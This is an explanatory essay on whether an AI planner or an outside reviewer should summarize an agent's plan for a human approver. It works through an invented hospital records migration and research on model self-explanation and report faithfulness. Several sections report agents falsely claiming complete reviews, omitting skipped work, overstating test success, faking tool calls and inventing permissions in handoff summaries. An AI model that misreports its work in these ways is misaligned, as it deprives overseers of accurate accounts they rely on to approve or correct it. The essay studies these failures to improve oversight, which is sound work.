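# Who should summarize an AI system's plan: its author, who knows it best, or an outside reviewer with no stake in it

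## The author, the outside reviewer and one example plan

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a long task by calling tools that let it read files, run commands or send messages. Before a large task, many agents write a plan, which a person approves or sends back. When a plan has hundreds of steps, that person decides mostly based on a summary. The obvious candidates to write the summary are the system that made the plan and a reader who had no part in it.

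The *planner*, or *author*, is the AI system that made the plan. Some of the later evidence concerns reports that AI companies write about their own models, and there the author is the company. The *approver* is the person who reads the summary and decides whether the plan goes ahead. An *outside reviewer* is a person, organization or separate AI system that did not make the plan and gains nothing from its approval. A *stake* is any benefit a writer gets from describing the plan favourably, such as money or reputation. For an AI system, the stake may be a reward in training, if training favoured plans that people approved. An *omission* is something the summary leaves out that the approver would want to know about the plan.

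### Why the approver reads a summary

The reason is that an agent can do more than its user is able to follow, as Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. They add that the evidence for the choices that matter is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. In one of their examples, an agent drops incomplete records from a dataset. That may be reasonable, but it changes which population the analysis describes, and the user might have wanted a say.

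Showing the approver everything does not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people miss small but important errors in a verbose step-by-step display. Catalan, Monderin and Dizon watched software engineers work with a coding agent for *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) and saw their engagement decline as the task went on. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, twelve regular users of generative AI described signs that they were becoming less careful, such as skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. The same team then gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. Participants readily caught the fault when a check visibly failed, but when nothing failed they often missed it and still felt confident.

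A plan awaiting approval is, I'd think anyone would grant, nearer to the silent case.

A plan is approved before anything has run, so the approver has no test results to rely on. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who found agent-written code hard to review. Some of them took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. With a plan, the summary guides what little checking the approver does, and its writer chooses what to include. Much is always left out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that even in reports on finished work, coding agents refer to only about one in eleven of their actions.

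### A hospital group moves its records

The following sections use an invented example. A hospital group wants to move its patient records to a new data centre and asks an AI system to plan the move. The plan has 400 steps (copy this database, compare these counts, switch over this hospital's log-ins) and 12 contingencies, which are branches to follow if something goes wrong, such as a copy failing its checks. The group's operations director has one evening to decide whether to approve the plan.

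The summary makes 40 checkable claims, meaning statements that someone could show to be false. Different claims have to be checked against different sources. A reader can check "Two copies of every record exist before the old system shuts down" using only the text of the plan, but would need the planner's notes to check "We chose the safest practical option." To find out whether the wards can cope with four hours without records, the reader would have to ask the wards.

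Two facts about the plan matter more than most of the 40 claims, and the summary could easily miss either.

Early on, the planner considered moving one hospital at a time, with the old data centre still running as a fallback. It rated this option safer but rejected it because it would have added three weeks. The finished plan moves everything in one weekend, and none of its 400 steps mentions the slower route. An outsider who reads the plan may well ask why the move does not go in stages, but cannot learn from it that the planner had compared the two options and chosen the less safe one to save time.

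The other fact is that nobody asked any clinic about downtime, the hours when staff cannot open the records. Anyone who has worked near a hospital would notice this gap unprompted, but the planner's instructions concerned databases, and nothing in its session brought the subject up. The gap is serious. *What Goes Up, Must Come Down*, an account of one health service's downtime procedure, explains that downtime is risky for patients because staff lose both patient information and critical functions of the record system.

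Both kinds of trouble have occurred in real hospitals. In September 2025 the Southern Trust, which runs two acute hospitals in Northern Ireland, was partway through a planned upgrade of its two data centres when a contractor's engineer applied new settings to the live centre instead of the idle one. Staff lost the network from 08:05 to 16:15, and the trust cancelled appointments for 1,647 patients. Southern Trust's *Incident Outcome Report* (2026), an independently chaired review, found the change-control process appropriate and the data centres well designed. An accurate summary of the upgrade could therefore have reassured its reader about both. The weak point was a single operation with one engineer on it, and the trust has since required a second engineer to watch such work.

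The London hospital group Guy's and St Thomas' ran 371 IT systems on two data centres that backed each other up. On 19 July 2022 a heatwave knocked out both. Over the next two weeks or so, the group carried out 84% of its usual July outpatient appointments and 68% of its usual diagnostic tests. In the group's review (Guy's and St Thomas', 2023), the deputy chief executive explained that the IT department's risk register had listed a data-centre failure, though not one caused by heat. Staff judged it too unlikely, after mitigations, to add to the corporate register, so the board never discussed it. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone meant to hide the risk from the board. The people who knew of it misjudged whether it was worth passing on.

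### Knowledge, stake and ability

People usually favor the author because it knows the plan, or the outside reviewer because it has nothing to gain. They often assume, without noticing, that one of these properties comes with a third, general ability.

*Knowledge of the plan* is information about how and why the plan took its current form. For a language model, this is in practice the text in its session: the instructions, the tool results and its own notes. *Ability* is general skill at reading a plan, finding its mistakes and applying relevant experience, including some idea of how clinics work. A stronger model from another company has ability without knowledge of the plan, since it may know a great deal about migrations but nothing about the three weeks.

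A *fresh-context copy* separates the two in another way. It is the same model as the planner, with the same ability, but started in a new session without the conversation in which the planner made the plan. It is harder to decide whether the copy has a stake in the plan. It has no earlier choices of its own to defend, but it had the same training, and if that training rewarded flattering accounts of plans, a new session does not undo the effect. Because it is doubtful whether the copy counts as an outside reviewer, it has a separate name here.

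There is some evidence that the session matters, independently of which model is used. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge the same action more favourably in the session that produced it than in a new one. They also found that telling a model it is the author does not have this effect by itself.

The direct test gives only weak support for the idea that a new session is enough. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script. The model that had written the pieces then looked for the errors, either in the original session or in a fresh one that saw only the finished work. Song scored the reviews by F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that rewards finding real errors and penalizes false alarms. The fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored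 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. An earlier version of the paper claimed a clear lead for the fresh session, but Song withdrew that claim after averaging over repeated runs and dropping one run whose records looked unreliable.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up experiment, tests other models as reviewers. It varies separately whether the reviewer has seen the original conversation, whether it is a different model, and whether it gets the original request along with the work. The strongest outside model did not differ significantly from the fresh-context copy. A cheap, lightweight outside model scored no higher than review by the same model, so being an outsider did not make up for weaker ability. Song concedes that the design cannot distinguish the benefit of a different model from that of a more capable one, since swapping the reviewer changes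 both at once. Both papers have a single author and have not been peer reviewed, and both test error-finding, which is only part of writing a fair summary.

The planner can hand over some of its knowledge, but not its ability. *Working materials* are whatever was produced while the planner made the plan: rejected options, assumptions, data, tool logs and the *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. *Access* is the wider term for anything beyond the text of the plan that the outside reviewer may see, question or run, such as questioning the planner or rehearsing a step on a test system.

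An *execution log* is a list of a system's actions, written by the surrounding software rather than by the system itself. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich build their study on the fact that the agent writes its plan and its final report but not the log. Before the hospital move begins, the only log is of the planning itself. That log could still be useful, for instance to show whether the planner ever opened a clinic timetable.

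The author can also lose access to these materials early. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve a plan from a short menu. With one setting switched on, the first choice approves the plan and clears the planning context. The agent can then no longer see the conversation in which it weighed the alternatives. Unless someone has kept a transcript, the author may answer with a guess when asked why it rejected the staged move.

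### What a bank's board heard

People have faced the same choice of writer without AI. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved five million customers' records to a new platform running on two new data centres. SABIS, a subsidiary of TSB's owner Sabadell, had built the platform. When TSB (2019) published an independent review of the affair, it said the board had approved the move based on attestations from its own executives, assurances from suppliers including SABIS, a series of successful rehearsals and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. Every account was transferred correctly to the penny, but extensive disruption followed. The two data centres were meant to be identical but differed in places, and testing had not picked this up.

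The law firm Slaughter and May carried out the review. It counted more than 2,000 defects at launch, and the board had heard about 800 of them, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. SABIS had also recommended testing only one of the data centres to avoid interrupting cash machines, according to Finextra's *TSB and Banco Sabadell slammed in meltdown post-mortem*. The safer option of testing both was rejected. In *TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown*, Paul Pester, the chief executive who left after the failure, claimed that this decision never reached the board, though he had his own reputation to protect. The regulators fined the bank £29.75 million and £18.9 million, according to the Bank of England.

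The TSB case is mixed evidence for using outsiders. Computer Weekly quotes the reviewers' complaint that the board took no independent advice on the project as a whole, but TSB did have outside experts look at how it governed the programme, and they judged the arrangements rigorous. TSB's board also disputes parts of the review. An outsider with only the project's documents would have read that the two data centres were identical.

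### Four arrangements

The sections that follow compare four ways of getting the hospital summary written.

1. The author alone. The planner writes the summary in the session where it made the plan, and the operations director reads that.
2. An outsider alone. A reviewer receives the 400 steps and 12 contingencies, nothing more, and writes the summary from them.
3. An outsider with access or working materials. The reviewer still writes the summary, but may also question the planner or read its notes on the staged move.
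4. The author's summary with an independent attestation. The planner writes, and an outside reviewer examines what it wrote.

Here, an *attestation* is an outside reviewer's signed opinion on whether another party's statement is fair, including the scope and method of the review. TSB used the word differently, for statements its executives signed about a programme they ran themselves. In the last three arrangements, the reviewer may be a person, a firm or a different model. A fresh-context copy of the author could also do the review, though it's unclear whether it would have a stake in the plan.

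## Estimating what only the author knows

The case for letting the planner write the hospital summary rests on information it has that a careful reader of the plan could not work out. Researchers can estimate how much of this information there is, at least for small decisions. They have a model and an outsider each explain a decision the model made. A third party then reads one of the explanations and predicts what the model would decide in slightly different cases. If the model's explanation leads to better predictions, the model has passed on information that the outsider lacked.

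The planner might explain its choice to move every hospital in one weekend by saying that moving one hospital at a time would have added three weeks. An outsider might say that a single move avoids running two systems side by side. Both explanations sound sensible, but only the planner's gives a reader reason to guess that it would have proposed moving in stages if the slower route had added only three days.

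The comparison with an outsider matters because a plausible explanation proves little by itself, even when a person gives it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson for the finding that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour and believe them. In a human version of the test, a manager explains why she turned down a supplier, and a colleague who saw only the bids explains it too. A third person uses each account to predict her next decision. If the colleague's account works just as well, the manager may also have guessed at her reasons from what would make sense.

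### Predicting a model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the test on 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025. The decisions were small, each with two possible answers. A model read a few lines about a patient and said whether the patient had heart disease, or read about an employee and said whether they would soon leave the company. Other questions concerned diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and the dilemmas of a driverless car.

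The researchers paired each question with a *counterfactual*, a nearby case that differs in a detail or two, such as the patient's age. They took most of these from other records in the same dataset, because earlier studies that inserted random words or had a model invent the changes often produced cases that made no sense. They used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, for a total of 7,000, and tested each pair as follows.

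1. The model under test answers the original question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and the counterfactual. It predicts how the first model will answer the counterfactual.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation in front of it.
4. The first model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether each prediction was right.

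The *simulatability gain* is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room available. They call the result *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

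For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. Accuracy rose by 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is 9.55 / 27.5, which means the explanations reduced errors by about 35%. An NSG of 100% would mean that the explanations allowed perfect prediction, and a negative NSG would mean that they made predictions worse.

All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a small Gemma model. Size helped among the Qwen models but made no consistent difference among the commercial ones. No explanation can make a model fully predictable if the model sometimes answers the same question differently. For one of the larger Qwen models, a predictor that always knew its most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, while the explanations reached only 36%.

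These figures average over five predictors. The weakest improved by about 12 points, while the strongest improved by only about 5, mainly because it already did well without the explanation. When shown a changed case, predictors tended to assume that the answer would change too. Explanations roughly halved that error, and this accounted for a good deal of the benefit.

### How much better than an outsider

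This shows only that explanations help, and an outsider's explanations might help just as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They did this only for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with an outsider's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
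|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The author won in every family and also beat stronger models, by margins too consistent to be chance. But the margins are small, and the outsiders' explanations delivered between 88% and 95% of the benefit of the authors' own. NSG is a share of the room for improvement, so a lead of 1.7 to 4.3 points comes to only roughly 5 to 12 extra correct predictions per thousand.

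The design probably overstates the author's advantage. The outside model was explaining its own answer, which happened to match, and nobody asked it to work out why the other model had answered as it did. An outside reviewer of the hospital plan would be trying to explain the planner's choices, and might close some of the gap.

The models' explanations of their own choices also sometimes failed badly. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading it. That happened in 5 to 15% of cases, and in about 7% for the leading models. Some of those predictors would presumably have been wrong without the explanation too, so "misleading" may be a little strong. In one driverless-car dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it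 followed the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the education level or occupation changed, but no more common when race, sex or age did. The models seem to have had trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts, rather than hiding prejudices as that example might suggest. Knowing this doesn't help an approver who reads a misleading explanation.

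### Models trained to explain themselves

The models in that experiment had no special training in explaining themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked what such training would add. They also examined what they call the *privileged access hypothesis*, that a model learns to explain itself more easily than another model learns to explain it.

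As a language model reads text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. Some patterns in these numbers respond to one kind of input, such as the names of cities. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe in words what such patterns responded to in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Another model then scored these descriptions out of 100 by comparing them with reference descriptions.

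The 8B model scored 76 when it described itself, while Llama-3.1-70B, with nearly nine times as many parameters, scored 64. The 8B model also learned faster. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% of its final score, whereas Qwen3-8B, an outside model of the same size, reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

Much of the larger model's handicap came from the way it was connected to the smaller one, so this result is not clear evidence that self-knowledge beats raw ability. The two Llama models use lists of numbers of different lengths, so the researchers had to add a layer that converted one format into the other. The 70B model scored 64 when this layer started with random values, and 74 when they first trained the layer to line up the two models' activations. On a harder test, with activations taken whole from ordinary text, the same change raised its score from 13 to 34, against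 50 for the 8B model.

Llama-3-8B, a close relative, described Llama-3.1-8B as well as that model described itself, with a score of 77. This is even stronger evidence against the idea of self-knowledge. Li and colleagues conclude that the more similar two models' activations are, the better one explains the other. On this reading, a summarizer's similarity to the author in architecture and training matters more than whether it is the author.

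The reading fits less well with another of their experiments, which uses only text and needs no conversion layer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as "Hint: A". The explainer model had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer and, if so, to what. After training on this task, Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 83% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen 58% of the time. That gap is much larger than any in the comparison by Mayne and colleagues.

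Without the training, however, Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself only 9% of the time. It predicted a change in fewer than one case in ten, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. If the instructions for the hospital move had included a remark like "most groups do this in a weekend", an untrained planner's assurance that the remark had no influence would be very weak evidence.

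### Reasons to doubt self-knowledge

Critics have looked for simpler explanations whenever a model seems to know something about itself. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Song and colleagues (not the Song who wrote *Cross-Context Review*). An earlier study had found that, after writing a sentence, a model could correctly report its own temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Song and colleagues asked models to write a "crazy" sentence or a "factual" one. The models generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw only the prompt and the sentence guessed just as well, so the first model had been judging its writing as any outside reader could.

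Aoki and colleagues define this strictly. A model has privileged access to a fact if it can recover the fact because its internal state contains it, and an observer who sees all of its input and output could not reliably do so. They then tested whether four models could deliberately change their internal state. Each model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score computed from its activations. The text never changed, so only internal control could raise the score. The effects were small and inconsistent. The experiment tested control, which is harder than reporting, so it is only indirect evidence against trusting a model's explanations.

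Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict the labels about as well from the words of the input, without access to the model's internals. After they scrambled the labels to break the link with the text's meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always guessing the more common label.

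An earlier experiment tested whether a model notices when researchers tamper with its activations to plant a concept. Singh and colleagues added cases in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Models that had passed the original test often reported tampering in these cases too. In the original test, they may have noticed something odd without knowing that it was internal.

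The small lead that Mayne and colleagues measured still stands. In their comparison the outsider saw the same question and gave the same answer, so both sides had access to clues in the input, and the author still did better. The critics accept that a model can have some advantage over an observer, but they undermine the idea that this lead must come from the model looking inward. Binder and colleagues, whose approach Mayne and colleagues followed, found that models predict their own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model does. But Singh and colleagues point out that those models had special training for the task, and that a model could succeed by simulating itself, running the hypothetical case and reporting the result.

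Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) weigh the results on both sides in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models. They judge that privileged access is possible on some tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

Whether the author introspects or simulates makes no difference to an operations director who wants an accurate summary, but it affects who can write one. If the author simulates, a fresh-context copy of the planner could run the same simulation, because it has the same parameters. Mayne and colleagues did not compare a model with a fresh-context copy of itself, so the "self-knowledge" they found could belong to the model in general rather than depend on the particular session.

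### What the working materials contain

For the hospital group, the planner's advantage has two parts. The *recorded* part is whatever its working materials contain, which the planner can hand over. This includes the three weeks if the planner wrote down its comparison of the two routes. The *unrecorded* part is whatever influenced the plan but was never written down. Perhaps the planner would have accepted a one-week delay for the safer route but never had a reason to say so, in which case an outsider would not find that threshold even by reading every note.

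Some results from Mayne and colleagues help separate what a model's reasoning trace records from what only the model knows. The Gemma models produce no reasoning trace, yet they explained themselves better than outsiders did, by 1.7 points. The researchers also turned off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and swapped their explanations. Each model's own explanation still did better, by 3.4 points for Claude and 8.9 for GPT-5.2, though the true value for GPT-5.2 could be anywhere from about 4 to 13. With reasoning on, the leads ranged from 4.7 to 6.6 points and did not grow steadily as the models reasoned more. Since the models had an advantage even without a trace, at least some of it must come from knowledge that a trace doesn't record.

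Traces may still be useful to an outsider. In the exchange of explanations, the outsider never saw the author's trace, so we don't know how much seeing it would have narrowed the gap. But a raw trace would serve the approver poorly, so someone still has to summarize it. For the Qwen models, predictors did better with the explanation, which averaged 135 words, than with the trace, which averaged 722. The traces may well have contained the same reasons, buried among others that the models did not end up using.

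An outsider might also use tools to recover what the author knows but didn't record. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) sets up a test in which a predictor judges whether a given change would have altered a model's behaviour. The predictor reads a transcript of the model's work and may then query tools that translate the model's activations into words. Barez and colleagues report that, in a test of this kind, such tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. Either the transcript already held most of what was useful for the prediction, or the tools are not yet good enough to find the rest. Either would be a reason for the hospital group to spend its evening on the planner's notes before trying such tools.

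### From a patient record to a 400-step plan

In the classification tasks, both sides read the same few lines, which contained all the relevant facts. The hospital's planner can also draw on its session, and an outsider may see none of it. The planner's advantage from that record could be large, and these experiments were bound to miss most of it, so the lead of 1.7 to 4.3 points does not estimate the value of all the information only the hospital's planner has. The experiments come closer to measuring whatever advantage the planner has beyond the record.

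Even that may not carry over to a plan. When Mayne and colleagues allowed the counterfactuals to differ from the original in more details, the explanations helped less. A single change to a migration plan, such as a different deadline or a hospital with no spare network, can alter dozens of steps. A yes-or-no answer is also far easier to score than a rewritten plan, and the researchers say extending their measure to free text remains an open problem. The models also had no evident stake in how they described their choices, but a planner may.

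Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Explanations achieved an NSG of 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the driverless-car dilemmas, where several of the smaller models' explanations made predictions worse. Choosing between a safer route and a faster one seems closer to the dilemmas than to the diabetes questions, so explanations of that choice may help less.

The hospital group could still run a rough version of the test on the decision it cares about most. It would write about 20 altered sets of instructions, such as one in which the staged move adds three days and another in which the old data centre has to close by Friday. New sessions of the planner would choose a route for each. A third party would then predict the choices from each of three summaries: one by an outsider who had only the plan, one by an outsider who also had the working materials, and one by the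 planner. Suppose the predictions are right in 11, 15 and 16 cases respectively. The planner's lead over the first outsider is five cases. The working materials account for four of them, which leaves only one to attribute to what the planner knew but had not recorded.

With 20 cases, a difference of one means nothing. Mayne and colleagues used thousands of pairs to detect a lead of a few points, so a test of this size could reveal only a large recorded advantage. The hospital group can also do something about that kind of advantage, by having the planner keep its notes and hand them over. If the group only wants to know what the planner would do with a different deadline, it can skip the explanations and run the planner again, as *Would this change your answer?* notes of its own test. The 20-case test is useful for deciding whose summaries to trust on the next plan, when nobody will have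 time for 20 reruns.

The test measures how well a summary conveys the author's reasons, even when those reasons are bad. In the main experiment, models' explanations helped predictors more when the models reported high confidence than when they reported low confidence, yet the high-confidence answers were correct less often (57% versus 68%). Similarly, a planner could explain clearly and faithfully why it chose the single weekend and still have chosen wrongly. The planner has no reasoning about downtime to convey, recorded or unrecorded, because it never considered the clinics.

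## Measuring how far the author's account departs from the record

An author can know more about its work than any outsider and still describe it badly. When there is an execution log, which the author does not write, researchers can measure how far the account departs from it by checking whether the log supports the account's claims and whether the account omits events in the log.

1. Split the author's summary into separate claims, each of which could turn out to be false.
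2. Look in the log for whatever would make each claim true. If the log contradicts a claim or contains nothing to support it, count a false or unsupported claim.
3. Go through the log and look for each important item in the summary. If it is missing, count an omission.

Suppose one claim in the hospital summary is that the planner read the network documents of every hospital in the group. If the planning session's log lists no such document for two of the hospitals, the claim is false. The summary may also leave out the staged move, which is an omission even if all 40 of its claims are true. False claims and omissions need separate counts, because a suspicious approver can look up a claim but has nothing to look up when the summary leaves out a subject.

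Neither count requires judging the author's motive. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, call a report unfaithful if it claims success that the recorded work does not support. They treat this as a mismatch between two texts rather than as evidence of deliberate deception. This definition suits the approver, who is equally misinformed whether or not the deception was deliberate.

### Reviews with unread files

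*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test made up of five long but feasible review jobs. Each job gave an agent between 100 and 519 files and asked for a one-page brief. One was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release, another to check a collection of mathematical proofs, and another to turn a software team's backlog into a plan for its next stretch of work. All the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so each model could have read them all. The instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

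Software then checked the log of each run and counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file had reached the agent. This standard is generous. Of the runs that met it for every file, 17.8% had still read less than half of the lines. A separate model compared the agent's brief with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review.

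In 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models, agents left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete runs (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

The models misled their readers in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs, and it never simply left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 had 82 incomplete runs. It made a false claim in only 8 of them but failed to mention the gap in another 54. Counting only false claims would make Grok look much more honest than Opus, yet 76% of its incomplete runs were misleading, compared with 59% for Opus.

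The researchers had also planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. They counted how often the agents failed to report the defects.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
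| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents missed defects about 1.8 times as often when they falsely claimed completeness as when they had touched every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed the most, but their readers knew that the review was partial. These rates pool five jobs of unequal difficulty, so they don't isolate the effect of skipping files. Still, there is a clear connection between reading the evidence and reporting the defect. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others.

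More thorough work did not make the remaining gaps easier to see. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to share the reading among helper agents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 81% to 94%. The more capable models in a family were also no more likely to disclose what they had skipped.

The likely explanation is a stake that comes from training. If graders see only the final report, they may prefer one that claims a full review to one that admits a partial one, which would teach the model to claim full reviews. Smyth and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. They also designed the jobs to make it hard for an agent to be thorough, after simpler collections of files had not reliably produced the behaviour, so 80.4% is not a rate to expect on every task.

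Some evidence suggests that an author's admissions deserve more trust than its claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building other agents and compares their final reports with the records. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion did. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that authors err in their own favor.

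The method assumes a genuine log, so the log is a useful check only if the author cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

### Reports that drift back to the plan

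OverclaimBench used invented jobs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 sessions in which real developers had used coding agents. They define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the final report refers to:

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions the report refers to}}{\text{all logged actions}}$$

The average omission rate was 0.906, hence the figure of one action in eleven. Most of this is due to length, since a typical session had 59 actions and its report made four claims. When the researchers gave a model only the reports and asked it to infer what kinds of action the agent had taken, its answers matched the logs poorly, with an average F1 of 0.20. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a thin report was a weak predictor of those changes.

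The formula gives every action the same weight, whether the agent read a file or deleted a database. By this measure, a hospital summary with 40 claims about one step each would omit 90% of the 400 steps, however well the planner had chosen which steps to include. The hospital group would learn more by listing in advance what it wants to know, such as which steps can't be undone, which options the planner rejected and whom it consulted, and then counting how many of these the summary omits.

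Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked what a report resembles when an agent has departed from its plan. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, editing and running commands. The *containment* of a report in another sequence is the share of the report's actions that appear there in the same order. *Repair* is the difference between two containments:

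$$\text{repair} = C(\text{report}, \text{plan}) - C(\text{report}, \text{log})$$

If a report implies four actions, and all four appear in order in the plan but only two in the log, repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to what the agent intended than to what it did.

Median repair across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would be a perfect match in order). Reports followed the log when agents kept to their plans, but tended to resemble the plan when agents abandoned it. The measure is coarse because the median report contained four claims. Repair and departure from the plan also both depend on the same log, so mistakes in labelling its actions could raise both and exaggerate the correlation.

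The researchers used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle, but its verdicts failed a check against human judgment. The researchers judged 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, and found 36% supported, compared with the model's 67%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.185. The model had found that 35.3% of all claims lacked support, and the researchers concluded only that the true figure is probably higher.

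One rejected claim was an agent's statement that "All tests pass." The agent's log contained searches through the test files but no sign that it had run a test. A lenient checker can accept such a claim because the log contains some test-related activity.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided this problem by having people compare the reports with the records. The study found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 work reports, or 37.24%. This is a share of reports, whereas the 35.3% is a share of claims, so their closeness is a coincidence. The two studies drew on the same public collection of sessions, so they are not fully independent.

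Yang and colleagues collected 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Only 13.3% simply misreported what had happened, such as by giving a wrong count or describing an edit that was never made. The collection leaves out mistakes too subtle for users to notice, so the true proportions may be different.

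In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the user's change was not where they wanted it. In another, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung immediately. Both agents had done real work, but they drew a broader conclusion from a successful check than it supported. A planner could make the same mistake by rehearsing a migration on one copy of a database and then telling the operations director that the migration works.

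Correcting such claims took a median of three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of agent time. If the user approves the plan before learning that a claim is wrong, the delay is the least serious consequence.

Yang and colleagues then built an automatic checker with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. It receives the report, the record of the work, and a guide to the kinds of false claim found earlier. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same material and only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A capable outside reviewer with a good record of the work may therefore also need instructions on what to look for.

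### Summaries that invent permissions

An agent may also write a summary for itself. When a session grows too long, the software has the agent summarize its work so far, discards most of the history and lets the agent continue from the summary. After that, much of the agent's information about the session comes from what it included in the summary.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested whether such handoff summaries contain permissions or restrictions that nobody gave. Small open models worked on office and coding tasks while a ledger recorded exactly what they were allowed to do. On a fresh set of tasks, the two models invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, and a permission in 0.1% and 1.3%. These rates are minimums because AI readers examined only the summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. The AI readers agreed only moderately with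 a human check.

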